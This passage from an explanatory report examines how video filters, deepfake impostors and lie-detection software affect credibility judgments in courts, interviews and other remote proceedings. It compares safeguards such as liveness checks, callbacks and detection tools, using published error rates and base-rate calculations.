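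The Justice Department's *Two US Nationals Sentenced* reports 18-month sentences for two other men who hosted laptops, the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. The department also announced the seizure of about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts in an earlier operation across 16 states.

These cases show that impostors have obtained remote jobs at many companies, but not how often they needed to alter their faces. In a July notice, the FBI (2025) said that helpers in the United States attend virtual interviews for the workers. A helper can do this with an unaltered face, so face-swap detection software would find nothing. Comparing the interviewee's face with a reliable identity document might expose the helper, but it would not reveal that a genuine applicant was using gaze correction.

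### The $25 million video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. He suspected fraud, but was reassured after joining a video call with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

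Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had apparently prepared the footage in advance from video and audio of the real people. The fake participants had the employee introduce himself and gave him instructions, but otherwise hardly interacted with him before the call ended. The fraud therefore did not require software that could hold a convincing conversation.

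The employee was right to be suspicious of the message, but he relied on the call to verify it, and the same criminals controlled both. The familiar faces on the call amounted to only one piece of evidence, because anyone who could fake one colleague could probably fake the rest, but he may have taken each face as a separate confirmation.

Recognizing a face on a call used to be better evidence than it is now. Suppose the employee thought there was a 50% chance that the message was fraudulent, and that a genuine financial officer would join a video call 90% of the time. If only 1% of criminals could produce a convincing copy of the officer, seeing the officer on the call would reduce the chance of fraud to about 1%. If half of them could, the chance would fall only to about 36%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a once-sensible check can become dangerous even when the person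 using it does nothing differently.

In September 2024, Ben Cardin, the US senator who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with an impostor who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had recently left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. Unlike the Arup employee, Cardin had a real exchange with the impostor. He became suspicious when the caller asked politically charged questions that seemed out of character, and he ended the call.

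### What overseers can check

Overseers usually know whom they are interviewing, so their main problem is deciding what to believe. A filter could matter more when they have few ways to check the answers without relying on the person's manner.

Parole boards can confirm a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses, and can call the employer or hostel named in a release plan, but they cannot check in the same way whether remorse is sincere. California's courts uphold a refusal of parole if there is some evidence that the prisoner is still dangerous, and accept that a lack of insight into the crime can be relevant. A board may judge insight partly from what the prisoner says, which a transcript preserves, and partly from how the prisoner looks while saying it. Prisoners generally cannot install a filter on the prison's computer, but the prison or the video platform might apply one.

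Regulators often have much better records. A financial regulator investigating insider trading can compare a trader's account with orders, phone logs and messages. It has less evidence when it interviews a proposed bank director to judge whether that person would challenge a powerful chief executive. References and past decisions help, but where they leave gaps, the regulator may rely on the candidate's confident manner.

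Inspecting a site by video lets the company choose what the inspector sees. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration asked some drug manufacturers to show their facilities by live video. An inspector can ask someone to read out a serial number or open a particular door, but cannot walk around the site alone or take a sample. A worker's gaze may also matter for reasons unrelated to lying. If a worker keeps glancing at someone off camera, a manager may be listening, and gaze correction or a replacement background could hide that from the inspector.

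Internal investigators can usually search company email, expense claims and building access records. These may settle whether an employee was in the office, but not what two people said in private. In a harassment case with no other witnesses, an investigator may be tempted to believe whoever seems more sincere. Earlier complaints, messages sent soon after the alleged incident and consistency between interviews are better evidence, though a truthful complainant may have none of them. An employer can find out whether the built-in effects were on if it supplied the laptops, but usually not if a former employee is calling from home.

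Legislators can collect documents before a hearing and use them to question a witness. In July 2020, the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified to a US House committee by video. The committee had obtained more than a million documents, and members confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails he had written about buying Instagram. A filter that made him look calmer would not have changed the emails. Legislators have less to check when a witness makes promises about a company's future behavior or briefs them privately without documents.

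### How these settings compare with courts

The following table describes typical American practice, although state laws and individual organizations' rules vary.

| Setting | Oath | Questions from an opponent | Record | Review | Power to require attendance in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil or criminal trial | Yes | Cross-examination | Full | Appeal | Subpoena, within limits |
| Job interview | No | No | Notes or recording, if kept | Rare, mainly discrimination claims | Can reject applicants who refuse |
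| Parole hearing | Varies | Limited | Often recorded | Narrow | Prisoner is in custody, but the board may choose video |
| Regulator's formal investigation | Usually | No; witness may bring a lawyer | Transcript | Later, if the regulator brings a case | Subpoena |
| Inspection interview | Rarely | No | Inspector's notes | Challenge to any penalty | Inspector can often visit |
| Internal investigation | No | Rarely | Notes or recording | Internal appeal or lawsuit | Employees only |
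| Legislative hearing | Often | Members of rival parties | Usually public | No ordinary appeal | Subpoena |

Cross-examination is a bigger difference than the oath, which matters less than the table might suggest. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal investigator about something important can be a crime even without an oath, while a job applicant who exaggerates seldom risks more than losing the job. An opposing lawyer has a reason to find the document that contradicts a witness and to notice that the witness seems to be reading. A recruiter with 40 interviews to watch may do neither, and a recorded interview doesn't allow follow-up questions.

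Records help most when the reviewer can see what persuaded the original decision maker. If an interviewer writes only that an applicant "lacked confidence", nobody can later tell whether the answers were weak or the webcam was badly placed. A recording would help, though it would usually preserve the effects of any filter the applicant used.

Requiring people to attend in person also solves only some of these problems. It makes impersonation much harder and lets the interviewer see whether the person has notes or someone prompting them. An employer can usually arrange a final interview in person without a subpoena, although travel costs and disability may make that unfair to some applicants. If a parole board or an internal investigator meets the person, software can no longer alter the cues, but judging sincerity from them is still unreliable.

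## Which safeguards are likely to work?

Remote proceedings have four separate problems. An impostor may take the speaker's place, someone may feed the speaker answers, software may change how a genuine speaker looks or sounds, and the person judging may rely too heavily on demeanor. Most safeguards address only one or two of these. Researchers have tested identity checks and detection software, but no published experiment appears to have measured how a rule about filters affects credibility judgments in real hearings.

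### Banning filters

A ban is meant to stop speakers from choosing a more flattering gaze, expression or voice. It is easy to announce but hard to enforce, because a meeting platform may not detect effects that the speaker's computer applied before the call. Honest people are also more likely to obey it.

In the earlier model, if 60% of liars and 40% of honest people use a filter that adds 0.5 to their scores, accuracy is 53.9%. If a ban stops all the honest users but only half the dishonest ones, accuracy falls slightly, to 53.5%, and the chance of being believed falls from 65% to 55% for the honest people who gave up the filter.

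A narrower ban makes more sense. It could cover gaze correction, added expressions, and replaced faces and voices, while allowing noise reduction, better lighting and a blurred background. The Teams experiments found no detectable effect of retouching on lie detection, so a court gains little by banning it. There is a stronger case for banning gaze correction because it can hide that a witness is reading.

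A clerk could ask each witness to show their camera settings before testifying. This takes a minute or two and would catch effects that a new laptop applies by default, but a witness determined to cheat could get around it. Lending witnesses a court laptop would be more secure but more expensive.

### Requiring disclosure

Disclosure is meant to help observers allow for an alteration, but the evidence that they can is poor. Warnings failed in the experiments on bad sound, and a disclaimer failed at the Arizona sentencing. Obvious avatars reduce trust in speakers in mixed calls, so a speaker who discloses a filter may be trusted less than one who conceals it.

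Disclosure is more useful if it comes early enough to act on. A judge who learns before the testimony that software is correcting a witness's gaze can have it turned off, which is better than trying to discount its effect afterward. The judge could also ask the witness under oath whether any software is changing their face or voice, or whether anyone is helping with their answers. Lying would then carry a penalty, and the other side could cross-examine the witness about the answer. Asking takes little time, but a witness who doesn't know what their computer is doing may honestly answer no and be wrong.

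### One filter for everyone

Letting only the host apply a filter, to all speakers alike, prevents an unfair advantage only if the filter hides any changes speakers have already made to their own video. For example, blurring every face would hide corrected gaze, but relighting every face would not.

Even if a host imposes the same filter on everyone, it can affect people unequally. Tracking may fail more often for someone who wears glasses or moves a lot, and a visible fault can make the speaker less credible. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg et al., 2026) reports three experiments with an educational video about viruses. A ghostly duplicate laid over the picture made the message less credible, and so did the flaws in a deepfake version of the presenter. The effect on a witness might differ, since the presenter was a stranger explaining science. A host would still need to test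 a filter on many kinds of faces before imposing it.

The simplest way to filter everyone equally is to turn off every camera. California courts already allow audio-only participation in many hearings. The California Judicial Council's *Draft Minutes of Open Meeting* (2026) include proposed guidance that a remote participant's inability to appear by video is not detrimental unless the court orders video or a statute provides otherwise. Going without video makes coaching easier to hide and signs of confusion or pain harder to notice. It could also make some decisions harsher, if it has the same effect as blurring faces in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

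### Checking who is on the call

The California guidance recommends holding participants in a virtual lobby until staff have verified their identity. It is advisory, and the Judicial Council is due to consider it on December 10 and 11, 2026. Comparing a participant's face with an identity document stops a careless impostor, but an impostor can use software to make their face on video match the document.

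A liveness check asks the person to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head or covering one eye, because face-swapping software often makes mistakes with unusual poses. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with six people. In 72 sessions, software replaced the person's face with somebody else's before the video reached the checking system. The system missed two of the 72 swaps and wrongly flagged four of the 36 genuine sessions.

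The researchers also measured how well a detector's scores separated swapped faces from real ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged scores over the gestures. But covering part of the face lowered AUC against one program from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because the attackers had switched on a feature that handles hands in front of the face.

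Attackers also took longer to complete each gesture, with medians of 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two programs compared with 3.1 for genuine users. That difference may disappear if the software gets faster. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) analyzed an eye-based check that relies on the time software needs to draw a fake. When drawing added a delay of 25 milliseconds, ten rounds of challenges raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.966, but with no delay the extra rounds did not help. A slow connection could also make an honest person look like an attacker, and someone with limited movement may be unable to do the gestures.

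Calling the person back on a number already on file is cheaper and does not depend on how good the fake is. It would probably have exposed the Arup fraud, because the criminals controlled the video call but, as far as anyone knows, did not control the real financial officer's phone. It fails if an attacker has changed the number in the records.

Neither method reveals notes or a helper in the room. A second camera, placed to the side to show the witness's hands and screen, is a direct way to check for them. It requires another device and exposes more of the witness's home, so a court might reserve it for testimony where coaching would matter.

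### Authentic video with altered eyes

A video feed can come from the right person and laptop, reach the court without tampering, and still show eyes that software has redrawn. Cryptographic signatures alone do not solve this, because a signature only lets the court's computer check that nobody has changed the video since a particular device signed it. Windows adds its effects before the meeting app receives the video, so if the laptop signed the feed after that step, the signature would be valid despite the altered gaze.

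The camera could sign the video before software applies any effects. But ordinary cameras adjust brightness and sharpness, and the platform later compresses the picture, so the court would need a list of permitted changes and a record of each one. An attacker could still point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, warn that labeling systems can give false reassurance about material that carries no label. A court would make a similar mistake if it treated a valid signature as proof of natural demeanor.

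### Automated detection

Detection software is meant to catch alterations that people miss, but most of it was built for recordings. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, classified 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 and found none that focused mainly on live video, although the search covered security conferences poorly. None of the 13 widely used benchmarks Raza examined targeted live conditions either.

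Compression is one reason that laboratory results do not carry over to calls. Many detectors look for fine pixel patterns left by the software that made the fake, but heavy compression destroys those patterns (*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, 2026). In tests in *Celeb-DF++* (2025), average performance on whole videos fell by 2.2% with moderate compression and 7.5% with strong compression. New kinds of fake seem to cause a bigger drop. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard laboratory dataset fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier test in which no commercial system reached 90% on fakes that circulated in 2024.

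Lin and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media, of which 141 were fake. All three did worse than a program that always answered "fake". Their published figures imply that one tool, AI or Not, wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Another, Hive Moderation, wrongly flagged only three but missed 93 fakes.

Results on live or nearly live video are better, but the tests are small. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a pilot with 50 ten-second clips, which the software processed in about 2.2 seconds each. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) used gaze to detect fakes in conversations involving 47 volunteers. People look at their partner's face more while listening than while speaking, and face-swapping software disturbs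 that pattern. The detector compared the apparent gaze with what was on the screen and was right 82% of the time. It could wrongly flag someone with a squint or an unusual way of making eye contact, or a genuine witness who uses gaze correction, because their eyes would no longer appear to follow the conversation.

Beauty filters cause similar errors in deepfake detectors. In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) trained two older neural networks, AlexNet and VGG19, to spot face swaps in celebrity videos and then smoothed the skin in the test images. The strongest smoothing made AlexNet flag far more genuine faces as fake and made VGG19 miss far more fakes.

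| Test | Fakes missed | Genuine video flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions with gestures (Firc and colleagues) | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Near-live pilot (*A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection*) | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Social media videos, AI or Not (Lin and colleagues) | 17% | 59% |
| Social media videos, Hive Moderation (Lin and colleagues) | 66% | 9% |
| AlexNet, no smoothing (Concas and colleagues) | 22% | 22% |
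| AlexNet, strongest smoothing | 8% | 57% |
| VGG19, no smoothing | 30% | 30% |
| VGG19, strongest smoothing | 48% | 25% |

A skin-smoothing filter could cause one detector to flag an honest witness and help an impostor get past another. Even when a detector correctly flags a retouched picture, the judge may take the alarm to mean that the witness is an impostor. Asking everyone to turn off cosmetic effects during the check would take almost no effort and would remove one innocent cause of alarms.

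### What an alarm means when face swaps are rare

California's courts hold more than 7,000 remote proceedings a day, according to the Judicial Council. Suppose they checked one person in each of 7,000 proceedings with a system as accurate as the one Firc and colleagues tested, and one in 1,000 of those people was using a face swap. The courts would be checking seven impostors and 6,993 genuine participants.

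Correct alarms: 7 × 70/72 ≈ 6.8

False alarms: 6,993 × 4/36 = 777

Share of alarms that are correct: 6.8 / (6.8 + 777) ≈ 0.9%

The system would catch nearly every impostor, but only about one in 115 alarms would be correct. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take staff about 65 hours a day. For half the alarms to be correct, the system could flag only about 0.1% of genuine participants. The real false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, based on 36 genuine sessions, runs from about 3% to 26%, and is probably too narrow because the sessions came from only six people.

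The same system is more useful when someone already has reason to be suspicious. If a clerk thought there was a 30% chance that a participant was an impostor, perhaps because the identity document looked wrong, an alarm would raise that chance to about 79%. That would justify a callback or an adjournment, but not rejecting the testimony. A full forensic examination takes longer, and Heaton and colleagues warn that requiring one for every disputed recording could severely slow the courts and disadvantage people who cannot afford an expert.

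None of these rates apply to gaze correction or an added smile. The live systems were built to detect replaced faces, and nobody appears to have published comparable false-alarm rates for subtle filters on a real person's face.

### Attendance in person

Meeting in person rules out live filters and makes impersonation and coaching much harder, but it is unlikely to make anyone better at detecting lies. The main drawbacks are travel, delay and lost work, and a victim may have to sit near the person they accuse.

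A supervised remote site could provide many of the protections of an in-person hearing. The witness would go to a nearby courthouse or government office, where an official would check their identity, supply the equipment and watch for notes or prompting. This would cost more than a call from home but less than a long journey. Courts could require witnesses to use such a site or attend in person when identity is in dispute or a case depends on one person's unaided memory.

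### Decisions that rely less on demeanor

These measures control what the speaker can do. Another approach is to give the speaker's manner less influence over the decision, which would help even when nobody detects the filter.

Structured questioning has the best experimental support. It tests a suspect's account against evidence such as a fingerprint, and a filter could not hide a contradiction between the two. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 82 Swedish police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect accused of stealing a wallet. All the trainees had evidence against the suspect, and the researchers taught half of them to hold it back, ask for a full account and then ask specific questions that covered the evidence without revealing it. Guilty suspects tended to avoid or deny details that the evidence could prove. The trained interviewers judged 85% of suspects correctly,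 compared with 56% for the untrained ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, about 11 to 48 points, and the method works only when the interviewer has evidence to hold back.

Asylum officers often have no such evidence. In its guidance, the UN refugee agency encourages them to assess each important fact for detail, consistency and plausibility, and to let the applicant explain any problem. This gives the officer something to record besides an impression. But for a 2002 study, Herlihy and colleagues interviewed refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice and found that discrepancies between the two accounts were common, even though these refugees had no need to invent a claim. A checklist that treats every inconsistency as a lie would therefore be unreliable, just as nonverbal cues are.

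Written reasons make a judge's impression of a witness easier to challenge if they refer to particular answers and documents. Recording only the impression, as the judge did in the case of the baby's fractured arm, does little. The chronology that Lord Justice Arnold wanted would have been more useful, because another judge could check it against the messages. The likely failure is that a judge who distrusts a witness's manner will search the file for an inconsistency and cite that instead. No well-known experiment shows how often a duty to give reasons prevents this.

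Rules that limit demeanor findings have the same weakness. Bradley and Farber's proposed ban on negative findings in video hearings could lead a judge to write "vague" where they would once have written "evasive". The ban would still let an appeal court strike out an explicit finding that an applicant avoided eye contact. Extending it to favorable findings would also stop judges from explicitly crediting an applicant for a corrected gaze, but it would remove some of the protection that the proposal is meant to give asylum seekers.

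Jury instructions often encourage reliance on demeanor. California's standard instruction for civil trials lets jurors consider how a witness looked, acted and spoke. Telling jurors to ignore demeanor would probably have a limited effect. Steblay and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies found that inadmissible evidence still influenced mock jurors after a judge told them to disregard it, although explaining why it was inadmissible helped.

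Telling people what to use instead may work better. Lob and colleagues' rule about detail improved accuracy, and Lim and colleagues reduced the extra suspicion of autistic speakers by asking observers to suppose the speaker was autistic. These were changes in ratings and simple verdicts, so they do not show that an instruction would change a trial's outcome.

A second reviewer could also read the transcript without seeing the witness. If the two reviewers disagreed, the first would have to explain what the transcript left out. This takes a reviewer's time and requires an accurate transcript. Reading the transcript removes the effect of the face and voice, but readers are not much better than viewers at spotting lies. In an experiment on lie-detection software, people who read short written statements were right only 46% of the time.

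### Lie-detection software

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software could detect lies better than people. Participants wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and earned a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. A language model trained on 1,536 of these statements correctly classified 67% of statements that were not in its training data.

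Another 2,040 people each read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. They knew that half the statements were false, and they earned 50 pence for a correct answer. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. One had no software, one always saw its prediction, and one could buy the prediction for 5 pence. The fourth could also ask for a prediction but never received it, so the researchers could test whether people who wanted the software were more suspicious. They found no strong evidence of this.

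Without software, people called only 19% of statements lies. That rose to 30% when everyone saw the prediction and 32% when people could buy it. About a third of those with the choice bought it, and when it said "lie", 85% of them made the accusation. Among people who saw the same prediction without asking, 40% did. The published percentages also allow a calculation of how many accusations were fair:

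| Who decided | Liars accused | Truthful people accused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without software | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| People who always saw the prediction | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| People who could buy the prediction | 33% | 31% | 51% |
| The software alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the share of liars accused and hardly changed the share of truthful people accused. Letting people choose whether to see it led to more accusations against both liars and truthful people. People who pay for a prediction may feel more committed to it, or may find it easier to accuse somebody when they can partly blame a machine.

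Using the software alone would be the most accurate option in this experiment but the worst for truthful people, because it classified nearly half of them as lying. Its "lie" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. A hearing officer who initially put the chance that an applicant was lying at 30% should therefore raise it to 42%, which still leaves the applicant more likely to be telling the truth. If only one statement in ten were a lie, about 84% of the software's "lie" verdicts would be wrong.

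The software analyzed text, so a gaze filter or an avatar would not affect it. A witness could still ask a chatbot to rewrite a prepared statement, and findings from statements about weekend plans may not apply to accounts of torture. According to Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds*, the researchers urge policymakers to reconsider lie-detection technology for sensitive decisions such as asylum claims. Their results support that caution, because a tool that is better than people on average can still do great harm to those it wrongly accuses, especially if officials consult it only when they are already inclined to trust it.

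### Exceptions for disability, privacy and protection

Some people need software to take part. In July 2024, Jennifer Wexton, a US representative whose neurological illness had impaired her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in an AI copy of her voice. A blanket ban on altered voices would silence a witness in her position.

If a witness uses AI software to communicate because of a disability, a judge could approve it in advance, after testing that it conveys the witness's words accurately, and tell the other side what it changes. The details of the diagnosis can stay private. The judge should also explain which cues the software might remove or create, such as a flat tone or a delay before each answer. If the witness can safely and easily produce an unaltered recording, the court could seal a copy in case someone later disputes the wording.

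Protecting someone's privacy often doesn't require changing their face. A person hiding from a violent former partner, for example, may need to blur the background so that nobody can recognize the room. If the other side fears that the blur hides someone coaching the witness, a court official could first look around the room on a private call.

Protected witnesses present a harder problem because their faces and voices could identify them. A 2009 UK law lets courts screen anonymous witnesses and alter their voices, but the judge and any jury must still be able to see the witness and hear the natural voice. Video makes this easier because the court can send a disguised feed to the public gallery and the original to the people deciding the case. The defense still needs enough information to challenge the witness, and the court has to verify the witness's identity privately.

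If jurors also see only the disguised witness, the disguise could affect the verdict in either direction. Visible distortion might make the witness seem less credible, as it did for the presenter in Wegmann and colleagues' experiments, or it might suggest that the defendant is dangerous. A live disguise can also fail briefly and reveal the face, and someone may be able to reverse a simple change in pitch. When a witness's life is at risk, a short broadcast delay would give staff time to cut the feed if the disguise fails.
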